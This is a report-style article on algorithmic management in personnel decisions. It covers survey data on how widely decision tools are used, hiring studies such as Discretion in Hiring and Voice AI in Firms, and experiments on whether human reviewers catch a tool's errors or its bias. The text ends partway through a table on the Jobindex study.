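# Human managers and AI in personnel decisions: how the job changes and how much human oversight should remain

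## What managers decide about people, and where software enters

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. Researchers introduced the term in 2015 for ride-hailing, where drivers receive their jobs and ratings through an app and may never deal with a supervisor. Conventional employers have since adopted the practice. In their workplaces, the software often supports existing managers, with more human oversight than on platforms such as ride-hailing apps, according to *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound.

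Much of this software only arranges work, for example by choosing which shelf a warehouse picker visits next. Some of it is used in personnel decisions, which are decisions to hire, reject, pay, promote, discipline or dismiss a person. A decision tool is software that produces a score, rank, prediction or recommendation for such a decision. It may be an AI model trained on thousands of old personnel files, or a fixed rule that flags anyone who clocks in late three times in a month. Fixed rules are easier to audit, but an employee can be dismissed because of either kind of tool.

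Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people watch, correct or stop these tools. Employers, courts and legislators disagree about how much of it the tools need, and the answer depends a good deal on what managers did before they had the software.

### Three parts of the job

Compliance is the duty to make lawful decisions and document them. A manager who warns one employee for lateness but not another should have a reason that a tribunal would accept. A decision tool helps by applying the same rule to everyone and keeping a record. But the manager is also responsible for using a score whose inputs she may not know. If the score counts medical leave against people, a dismissal based on it can be illegal whatever her motives were.

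Retention means keeping the employees the employer doesn't want to lose. Much of it depends on managers noticing signs that someone might leave, such as no longer speaking up in meetings or asking twice about a different shift. A tool that predicts resignations can flag an employee to his manager before he has raised anything, and she then has to decide whether to act on a guess about his intentions.

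Some of this work is less effective when software does it. Riso and colleagues describe a 2024 field experiment by Margalit and Raviv with 1,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Workers who received positive feedback from an algorithm put in less effort and produced poorer work than workers who received identical feedback from a human manager. The effect may differ in size for a team that shares an office, since these workers were strangers doing piecework online. Still, it is hard to see why praise from software would mean more to someone whose manager works nearby.

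Talent management covers choosing, assessing and developing people. When software ranks the applicants for a job, the manager decides where to depart from the ranking instead of forming a view of each applicant from scratch. She may never open the files of those at the bottom.

These duties can conflict. A formal warning for lateness may help with compliance but hurt retention if the late employee also trains all the new starters. Software that scores only attendance cannot account for that.

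### How much the employer hands over

The usual division of tools into those that assist a manager and those that replace one is too coarse for most purposes. For example, when an employee clocks in late for the third time in a month, the same attendance software could respond in four ways.

| What the software does | The late employee | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reports facts | The manager sees three dates and the minutes missed | He gets no warning |
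| Recommends | The manager sees the same record, with advice to issue a written warning | He gets no warning |
| Acts unless the manager objects | The software drafts a warning and sends it on Friday at five | He gets the warning |
| Acts alone | The software sends the warning at once | He already has the warning |

The last column matters most. When a manager is too busy to review a proposed warning, the employee gets no warning if the software only recommends it, but does get one if the software acts unless she objects. In the second case, the company can still describe the warning as her decision, although she never read it.

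The degree of delegation also determines how easily a manager can use private information, meaning what she knows about a person that the tool does not. Suppose the employee has been driving his father to dialysis and cleared it with her in advance. If the software only reports facts, she can easily take this into account, because she makes the decision herself. If it recommends a warning, she has to override it, meaning decide against its recommendation, and may have to explain why. If it acts alone, she can't use what she knows until after the employee has received the warning.

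Even a report that only states facts influences the manager a little. Someone chose to count minutes of lateness and set the threshold at three, so a colleague who arrives on time and idles until ten o'clock never triggers an alert.

An employer can automate some decisions more than others, for example by letting software handle shift swaps alone but only report facts when a dismissal is possible. The most automated case is the AI manager, an AI system that assigns work to people and evaluates them, as at the shop Andon Market.

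### Where a person can step in

In human review, a person with authority to change a particular decision or recommendation examines it. Lawmakers in California and Colorado have tried to define the term. Here the manager opens the record before the warning goes out, remembers the dialysis and cancels the warning. Reviewing each decision lets managers use private information before the decision takes effect. But reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and a manager with forty warnings to review in a morning will probably not read the fortieth carefully.

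Supervising the whole system means examining totals across many decisions. For example, someone in the personnel department might count the warnings issued in a quarter and find that most went to the night shift, whose only working time clock is at the far gate. No single employee's file would show that pattern. Employers use the same kind of counting to find adverse impact, which occurs when one protected group passes a selection method at a markedly lower rate than another. However, the totals can look acceptable even when the tool is wrong about many individuals.

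An appeal comes after the decision. An employee who contests a warning can supply the facts himself, including some that neither the software nor his manager had. But people can appeal only if they know there is something to contest, and an applicant whom a tool ranked three-hundredth usually learns only that he was rejected. Appeals also take time, and although an employer can easily withdraw a warning, giving someone his job back after two months without pay repairs only part of the damage.

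An employer can use all of these together. CEC European Managers, a European organisation that represents managers, supports more than one in its statement *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026). The statement calls for human review of automated evaluations before serious consequences follow. It also asks that managers know enough to question vendors and assess risks, which is closer to supervising the system. It says managers stay accountable even where software carries out the daily control.

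### How common the tools are

The best cross-country figures come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2024 it surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone, at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. It asked whether their firms provided software for each of 15 purposes, from allocating shifts to sanctioning poor performance. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports the full results. A later OECD brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of firms in the United States had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

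Those headline numbers give a shift scheduler the same weight as software that picks out people to punish. The OECD's category of evaluation tools, which set targets, reward or sanction performance, or keep a leaderboard, is a better guide to personnel decisions. Around 90% of American firms reported having these tools, about the same share as for other kinds, but the European average was 35% and the Japanese figure was 11%. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had software for rewarding good performance and 14% for sanctioning poor performance.

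The OECD also counted any software, with or without AI, and other surveys come out far lower:

- Riso and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 41,000 European workplaces in which 9% used machines to allocate tasks, hours or shifts and 7% used them to monitor performance or behaviour. They put the gap down to that survey's narrower questions and to the OECD's focus on larger firms.
- Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, asked the workers instead, 70,316 people across the EU. Employers digitally monitored the working hours of 37% of workers, and software allocated the working time of 24%.
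- For AI alone, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses US Census Bureau data, puts the share of American firms with AI in any business function at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%.

So the 90% describes software in general, and anyone who quotes it as a figure for AI is overstating the case several times over.

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools had improved their own decisions, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. These were self-assessments, and nobody checked the decisions. American managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

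Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong. 27% said they could not follow the software's logic, and the same share cited inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health. The worries about accountability and logic are directly relevant to compliance, because a manager who cannot tell why the software flagged the latecomer cannot properly document the reason for warning him.

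A newer American survey had less favorable results on decision-making. SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, polled its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Half of the respondents said AI had not improved their decision-making, and 41% said it had improved it slightly. SHRM did not weight the answers, and it gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another, so the percentages are best read as approximate. They do not necessarily contradict the OECD's, because SHRM asked personnel specialists about AI, while the OECD asked mid-level managers about all kinds of software.

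In SHRM's sample, 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in human resources, with 27% using it in recruiting and 2% or less in compliance. AI therefore enters mostly through talent management, and it creates compliance work that many of the people responsible are not ready for. In states with laws on AI in employment, 57% of respondents did not know that those laws existed.

### Managers and their chatbots

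Some managers use a chatbot on their own rather than a tool their employer bought. The most quoted figures on this come from an online poll of 1,342 American managers, commissioned in June 2025 by Resume Builder, a company that sells résumé-writing tools. The poll was designed at least partly to attract press coverage. Of the managers polled, 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those, or about 61% of the whole sample, used it for decisions about the people who report to them. The poll's most striking percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of that 61%. The right-hand column below converts them to shares of the whole sample.

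| | Share of managers who use AI to manage people | Approximate share of all managers polled |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to determine raises | 78% | 48% |
| Use AI to determine promotions | 77% | 47% |
| Use AI to determine layoffs | 66% | 40% |
| Use AI to determine dismissals | 64% | 39% |
| Let AI decide without human input often or always | 21% | 13% |
| Have formal training in using AI ethically to manage people | 32% | 20% |
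| Have no training at all | 24% | 15% |

Even the converted figures are imprecise. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) notes that a manager who reports using AI this way may only have had it organise data for a performance review. Other polls give different figures. In a 2026 survey by the company Headway, cited in TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?*, 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, down from 41% in a similar survey a year before.

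In Resume Builder's survey, 53% of the managers who used AI named ChatGPT as their main tool. *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) suggests that such use may go further than employers realise. If so, employers cannot supervise it, because they do not know it is happening.

A second vendor's poll, ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026), covered 1,000 American managers at companies with more than 500 employees. All of them already used AI in decisions about their staff, so the poll doesn't measure how common the practice is. Of these managers, 38% had received no training or guidance on using AI ethically for these decisions, and 58% could not confirm that their company had tested the AI for bias. Among those who used AI to help decide layoffs, 31% had it factor in sick days or medical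 leave and 14% had it factor in age. Considering either can make a layoff unlawful.

In the same poll, 91% of managers said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with, and nearly all the managers Resume Builder surveyed a year earlier said something similar. Those are statements of intent, and a manager can't disagree with a recommendation she hasn't seen. Yet 43% had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision with no human review. Among managers who were very confident in the AI's layoff decisions, 80% had done this, compared with 14% of those who were not very confident.

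## Hiring tests and AI interviews: when managers should overrule the score

Nearly all the managers in the recent polls said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with. Whether this helps their employers depends on why they disagree. A manager may know something the score doesn't reflect, for example because she once worked with the applicant, and that is the main argument for letting her overrule it. But she may also just like him, or misjudge him. The override looks the same in the records either way, so an employer has to check how the people she hired turned out.

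In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li did that check using records from 15 firms. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the final version in 2018.

### A test that managers could overrule

All 15 firms hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The authors had to keep the job confidential, but they compare it to data entry, grading standardised tests and call-centre work. Each employee worked alone. Turnover was a constant problem. Among workers who had left, the median stay was 99 days, including several weeks of paid training at the start.

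The managers in the study were recruiters who generally did not supervise the people they hired. At first they relied on interviews and résumés. Then the firms bought an online test, which took applicants 30 to 60 minutes and covered technical skills, personality, reasoning and hypothetical work situations. The vendor had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later records, especially how soon they quit, and used the correlations to rate each new applicant green, yellow or red. Of the applicants, 48% were green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to take the colour into account but let them hire whomever they preferred.

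The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, which made it possible to compare hires made with and without it while allowing for differences between sites and hiring dates. The data covered about 266,000 hires, a third of them made after the test was introduced. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, and the share who lasted six months rose by 6 percentage points. Managers kept their discretion throughout, so this gain came from the test and the managers together.

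### What happened when managers made exceptions

The authors call it an exception when a manager hires a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one goes unhired. A simple count of exceptions would be unfair to a manager with few green applicants, so they calculated a rate for each manager, site and month. Each yellow hire counts once for every green applicant left unhired, and each red hire once for every green or yellow applicant left unhired. They then divided the total by the highest total possible with the same applicants and number of hires.

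Suppose a manager has three vacancies and ten applicants, of whom five are green, three yellow and two red. She hires two greens and a yellow. She has passed over three greens for the yellow, which counts as three exceptions. The maximum is 19, which she would have reached by hiring both reds and a yellow, so her exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. If she had hired a red instead of the yellow, the rate would have been 32%.

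The average exception rate was 22%, and some of the 445 managers made exceptions much more often than others. When a manager's rate was one standard deviation higher, her hires left about 6% sooner, or roughly a week, even compared with those of managers at the same site who had similar applicants. A firm staffed by managers at the 10th percentile of the exception rate would keep its workers an estimated 15% longer than one staffed by managers at the 90th. The test also helped less where managers often overruled it. It lengthened stays by about 26% at sites with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% at sites one standard deviation above the average.

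Hoffman and colleagues interpret this using a model of a manager's choices. In the model, a manager makes more exceptions if she has better private information, because she more often knows something that outweighs the colour, or if she has stronger biases. Exceptions based on good information should produce better hires. In the data, managers who made more exceptions had worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know more. Some of the exceptions may well have been right, but the records contain no reasons, so nobody can tell which.

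### How far the result reaches

Judging hires by how long they stay favours the test, since the vendor built it mainly to predict who would leave. A manager who knowingly hired fast workers who might not stay would look mistaken by this measure. The study looked for such a trade-off at six firms that recorded output per hour. People hired by managers who made many exceptions were no faster, and the margin of error allowed for only a tiny gain. Managers could still have been choosing people for accuracy or patience, which the study did not measure.

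The data also could not show how rejected applicants would have done. The nearest substitute was applicants whom a manager passed over in one month and the firm hired in a later one. Greens in this group stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer, gaps that are harder to attribute to chance. But because the firms eventually hired these applicants, they were probably better than the greens who were never hired, so the comparison makes the managers' decisions look somewhat worse than they were.

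The data also leave out job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, she appears to have overruled the test when she actually followed it. The result held in a sample limited to applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely to have happened.

In deciding when managers should overrule the score, I would give the most weight to the kind of job. A recruiter who interviews someone for a data entry job and never works with him has little information that the score lacks, and few chances to learn that she misjudged him. A manager may have much more useful information if the work is more complex or she will supervise the person she hires. The paper also cites research on a high-skilled service profession in which managers' discretion over performance management was valuable.

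The study is therefore good evidence against unlimited overrides in jobs like these, but weaker evidence for banning overrides entirely, because none of the firms did that. The paper suggests limiting discretion mainly for managers who make many exceptions, or giving managers more feedback about how their hires turn out.

### Two estimates of one applicant

A manager's opinion can be worth using even if it is less accurate than the test. Suppose the test and the manager each give an unbiased estimate of how many days an applicant will stay, and their errors are independent, with variance T for the test and M for the manager. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so the test gets a weight of M/(T + M) and the manager T/(T + M). The weighted average's error variance is TM/(T + M), which is always smaller than T. So adding an unbiased manager's estimate always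 improves on the test alone, though only slightly if the manager is a poor judge of people.

Now suppose that the manager overrates this particular applicant by b days. The average takes on part of that bias, in proportion to her weight, and its expected squared error becomes

TM/(T + M) + b²T²/(T + M)².

This is smaller than T, the squared error of the test alone, only if b² is less than T + M.

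Suppose, for illustration, that the test's typical error is 30 days and the manager's is 40, so T = 900 and M = 1,600. The test then gets 64% of the weight and the manager 36%. Her opinion helps as long as her bias is under 50 days, the square root of T + M.

| | Applicant who once did similar work for her | Applicant who played for her old rugby club |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's bias in his favour | 20 days | 70 days |
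| Squared error of the weighted average | 576 + 52 = 628 | 576 + 635 = 1,211 |
| Typical error of the weighted average | 25 days | 35 days |
| Typical error of the test alone | 30 days | 30 days |
| Should the employer use her opinion? | Yes | No |

Only bias that differs between applicants does this damage. A manager who overrates everyone by 70 days still puts them in the right order.

The example also shows when an override is justified. In the study, among workers who had left, greens had stayed 122 days on average and yellows 110, a gap of 12 days. With the weights above, a manager should prefer a yellow to a green only if her own unbiased estimate puts the yellow more than 21 days ahead, because 36% of 21.3 equals 64% of 12. If she follows her estimate alone, she does worse than the test even for the former colleague, where her typical error is about 45 days. Her knowledge of a candidate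 can therefore improve the decision if she combines it with the score, but make it worse if she uses it instead.

In real cases, the employer doesn't know T, M or b, and the errors are not independent if the manager saw the colour before she formed her opinion. She can reduce this dependence by writing down her own estimate before she sees the colour.

### AI interviews with human decisions

In a newer experiment, AI collected the information and people did the scoring, whereas the hiring test had given managers a score. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with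 an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 applicants choose.

The AI agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. After the interview, all applicants took a standardised test of English and reasoning. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

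| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, as a share of those who started | 82% | 82% |

The first three rows are shares of all applicants in each group. In relative terms, the AI group had 12% more offers, 18% more starts and 17% more people still employed after a month. Of the company's recruiters surveyed, 48% had predicted lower retention after AI interviews and 13% had predicted higher retention.

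The last row, calculated from the published counts, qualifies the result on retention. Among people who started work, those interviewed by AI were no more likely to last the month than the others. The whole gain came earlier, because more applicants received offers and a larger share of those who accepted turned up and passed the final checks (73% against 69%). That is still useful to a call centre, and the extra hires were about as good as the usual ones, as far as a month's employment can show. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the productivity of hired workers did not decline.

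Transcripts suggest that AI interviews led to more offers partly because they covered more topics, an average of 6.8 compared with 5.5 in human interviews. Comprehensive interviews were more likely to lead to an offer. Human interviewers also stopped more interviews early because an applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough. However, 7% of the AI interviews failed because of a technical fault, and another 5% ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI.

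At sites where applicants came in person, recruiters gave AI interviews slightly higher marks than their own, yet relied on those marks less. A one-standard-deviation better interview mark raised the chance of an offer by about 9 percentage points after a human interview and by between 4 and 5 after an AI interview. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the English test instead. In the terms of the example above, they acted as if AI interviews gave a noisier estimate. If the AI gathered better information, they may have been underusing it, but a recruiter may also judge a recording less reliably than a conversation she took part in.

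AI interviews did not speed up hiring. The AI could interview people sooner, but recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 after a human one. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with AI and 19 without.

Humans made the hiring decision in every group, so the experiment is not evidence that software should make it. The experiment also doesn't cover long-term performance. The jobs were entry-level and had high turnover. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's caution that the current technology probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. He took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

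### What applicants preferred

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI, probably in part because it could call at any hour. Applicants assigned to the AI and those assigned to a human interviewer were about equally likely to recommend the company and to accept an offer. Those interviewed by the AI found the conversation less natural, but about 3% of them reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by humans. Only 14% of those invited to the survey completed it, so the discrimination figures come from a few dozen people.

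Applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a human. An employer could therefore treat the choice as information about applicants, and it could count against them without their knowing. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up in which Jabarian and Reshidi modelled this possibility with data from the same trial. In their model, when the firm uses the choice, strong applicants gain and weak ones end up worse off than under random assignment. When the firm ignores the choice, it makes more bad hires.

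The preference for AI may not extend to other formats. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Requiring applicants to record answers with no interviewer present reduced the share who continued by 53% compared with requiring no interview, while a live online interview reduced it by 20%. The recorded format put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women more than men. A company that looks only at the people who finish will miss this loss. Unlike the applicants in the Philippines, these applicants could not have a conversation with the AI, and they were choosing whether to continue at all.

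*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI reacted better to the organisation if a human manager reviewed the decision. This finding is about applicants' reactions, and the manager's review may not have made the decision any more accurate.

### Newer evidence on private information

Avery and colleagues also had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded interviews, then looked up the applicants' careers a year later. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting who had found a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of the first answer influenced how they judged the rest. They also gave many applicants similar marks, which made it hard to tell them apart. These are the kinds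 of noise and bias that M and b stand for. However, applicants who do well in the labour market may not do well in the job advertised, and a hiring manager might know more about that job than an outside recruiter.

Better information can also justify departing from a score. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested this on micro1, a recruitment platform where two of them work. In the first of two experiments, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to recruiters who saw only a résumé and an automated résumé score or to recruiters who also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager interviewed the finalists without knowing which group they came from. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

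The recruiters with the report chose people whose résumé scores were about six points lower out of a hundred. They had evidence about skills that the score did not include, and their choices were better, even though the measure in *Discretion in Hiring* would make them look like managers who make too many exceptions. The résumés also needed checking, because in the second experiment, run in a live hiring process, about 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill that they could not demonstrate at all.

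These results are less certain than they look. The first experiment had 140 finalists. The second had 70, and its 20-point difference could plausibly be due to chance. In both, about three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview did not complete it. Passing an interview with a hiring manager is also only a stand-in for doing the job well.

### What is left for the manager

Someone still has to choose what the tool optimises. The vendor designed the hiring test mainly to reduce turnover, and hires did stay longer, with no clear change in output per hour. An employer that cares more about accuracy or promotion potential needs a tool trained on those outcomes, and the managers who run the work are best placed to judge which outcomes matter. They are also likely to notice what a chosen outcome leaves out. A test that selects for long tenure may favour people with few other options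 and may have an adverse impact.

The manager's second task is to supply information the tool lacks. Checkable facts, such as that the applicant did this job at another branch or can't get to the site before the first bus, deserve more weight than impressions. A feeling that he would "fit in" may simply reflect a shared interest, such as rugby. The manager should also check whether the tool already uses what she knows. If the test includes questions about work experience, counting that experience again in his favour makes her estimate less independent and therefore less useful.

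Finally, the manager should record why she overrode the score before she knows how the hire turns out. Hoffman and colleagues had to infer bias from patterns across hundreds of managers because nobody had kept such a record. One manager's results would not have been enough. Managers in the study averaged about 205 hires each after testing began, and how long hires stayed varied so much that reliably detecting a 12-day difference would take roughly 2,000 hires of each kind.

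An employer therefore learns more if it pools overrides from many managers and sorts them by reason. It might find that people hired through an override because they had done similar work before stay longer than applicants rated green who were hired in the same months, while those hired because they interviewed well leave sooner. It could then stop accepting interview impressions as a reason for an override and ask the vendor to add a question about similar work to the test.

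## Recruiters in experiments: do people catch a tool's mistakes?

Many employers have a person review a decision tool's recommendations before acting on them because they expect that person to catch the tool's mistakes. Personnel records like those in *Discretion in Hiring* are a poor way to check this, because they don't show how most rejected applicants would have done in the job. In an experiment, researchers can know the right answer for every applicant, so they can count both the mistakes that reviewers correct and the ones they add.

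Reviewers may trust the tool too much (automation bias) or reject its advice even when it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Both have appeared in hiring experiments, sometimes in the same people.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse tool

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested how a tool's quality affects the people who use it. The participants were 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience, paid their usual hourly rate (about $40 on average) plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test for an OECD survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew who was good enough.

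Some recruiters worked without a tool. The others each received one of three tools at random: one was right about 75% of the time, one about 85% of the time, and one almost always. They knew how accurate their tool was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each, and the results come from the remaining 32. The recruiters' figures below are estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters and between applications.

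| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Nearly perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' decisions that were correct | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommendations that recruiters followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds spent on each application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua explains this by arguing that people stop paying attention when a tool is good. In his model, a recruiter examines an application properly only when the tool leaves her unsure enough to make the effort worthwhile. A more accurate tool leaves her unsure less often, so she misses more of the mistakes it still makes. The times in the table fit this. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those with no tool, while those with the 85% tool spent no longer. However, the recruiters with the 75% tool did not open significantly more of the applicant's details.

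The evidence that the better tool led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point gap in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also took account of how confident recruiters were, the group with the 75% tool did better, but the difference was only borderline significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions also praised the two tools in different words, so the tools' accuracy figures may not have caused any difference. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

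Collins also points to a much larger gap in the same results, between the 85% accuracy the better tool would have had on its own and the 74% accuracy of the recruiters who used it. Recruiters with the nearly perfect tool rejected about 15% of its recommendations and were almost always wrong to do so. Both groups spent less time on each application than the group with the 75% tool, but they still overrode their tools far too often.

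The recruiters had little chance to do better in this task, because they had no private information about the applicants and were told to consider only maths. A manager filling a real vacancy might know that the job involves calming angry clients. The effect of experience depended on the tool. Recruiters with considerable experience accounted for most of the benefit of the 75% tool, but they gained less than the others from the nearly perfect one, about 11 points against 17. They seem to have relied more on their own judgement, which worsens results when the tool is better.

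### The arithmetic of review

Whether review reduces errors depends on three quantities. Suppose a tool errs in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors and wrongly reverses a share r of the tool's correct outputs. The error rate after review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r.

This is lower than e only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × r.

Suppose a tool errs on 50 of 1,000 applications, and a reviewer corrects 40% of the errors but also reverses 3% of the 950 correct outputs. She fixes 20 errors and adds 28.5, which leaves 58.5. Her review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

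She is not a bad reviewer. She is 13 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one, but right outputs are 19 times as common. The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for her to help. If she still corrects 40% of the errors, review stops being useful once she reverses more than the following share of correct outputs:

| Tool's error rate | Highest share of correct outputs she can reverse without adding errors overall |
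|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% |
| 15% | 7.1% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

An employer that buys a better tool and leaves its review procedure alone can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters were well past the limit. With the 85% tool, they raised the error rate from 15% to about 26%. To do that, they must have reversed at least one in eight of the tool's correct recommendations, and more if they also caught some of its mistakes. With the 75% tool, they corrected about as many errors as they added.

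The formula treats all errors alike, which is often wrong in personnel decisions. A tool that wrongly recommends someone for interview wastes an hour of the employer's time, but if it wrongly rejects a good applicant, he loses the job and the employer never finds out. A reviewer who reads only the rejections, and sometimes rescues a weak applicant by mistake, may therefore be worth having even if she raises the total number of errors. To allow for this, an employer can weight each side of the comparison by how serious its errors are.

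She also doesn't have to review everything. Suppose the tool's scores mark 100 of the 1,000 applications as borderline, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. If she reviews only those, at the same rates as before, she corrects 12 errors and adds about 2. The error rate falls from 5% to about 4%, and she has ten times as long for each file. This works only if the tool's errors tend to be among the applications it scores as borderline. A biased tool can misjudge a whole group of applicants while giving them scores far from the borderline, and then most of its errors will be among the 900 files that nobody reads.

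### Reviewing a biased tool

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct racial bias in a tool's recommendations. Its 528 online participants in the United States chose candidates to interview for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round they had four minutes to pick three of five men. Two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally qualified. Names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated their race. The fifth man was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check.

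Participants did one round without recommendations and three with them. The recommendations looked like the work of an AI model, but the researchers had set them to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For moderate bias they copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates, or reversed those rates. These were the results for the better-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the recommendations favoured White candidates | Probability that participants chose mostly White candidates |
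|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no bias of their own in these jobs, but they reproduced moderate bias in the tool's recommendations nearly exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices. When the tool severely disfavoured White candidates for the better-paid jobs, its recommendations cut these participants' preference for White candidates by about 45 percentage points.

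Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, following the tool never led to a worse choice in any one round. A participant who could not decide between two men had some reason to use the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The result therefore leaves open whether people would follow a biased tool when another candidate was clearly better, but it does show a limit of reviewing decisions one at a time. Severe bias is visible in a single shortlist, because both men the tool recommends are of the same race, while moderate bias becomes visible only when someone counts the choices across many shortlists.

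Professionals behaved differently, but the bias still affected their decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Half made hiring decisions, and the rest made similar decisions about loans. The job applicants were real people who had spent five minutes adding up numbers. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person hired had solved more sums.

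A third of the professionals had no tool. Another third had a "generic" tool that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" tool that ignored both. The researchers told users which tool they had, and warned those with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

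The professionals made little use of either tool. Even when a tool graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than colleagues without a tool, although most would have earned significantly more by following it every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Yet the tools affected who got hired or received a loan. Without a tool, the professionals favoured women over men. With the fair tool this preference disappeared, and with the generic tool it turned into discrimination against women. The generic tool also led to discrimination against Italians.

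These professionals gave up most of the benefit of the tool's accuracy and still took on some of its bias. An employer can't assume that sceptical managers or a warning label will protect against a biased tool. A fair tool is not a complete solution either, because the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with a tool as without one.

The most favourable evidence for human reviewers comes from ordinary work, not an experiment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a tool has first offered them 100 recommended candidates, which they can check or skip. The study compared the rates at which women and men were selected, expressed as a ratio. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and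 an American rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign of adverse impact.

| How Jobindex might select candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Contact the tool's top recommendations automatically | 0.70 |
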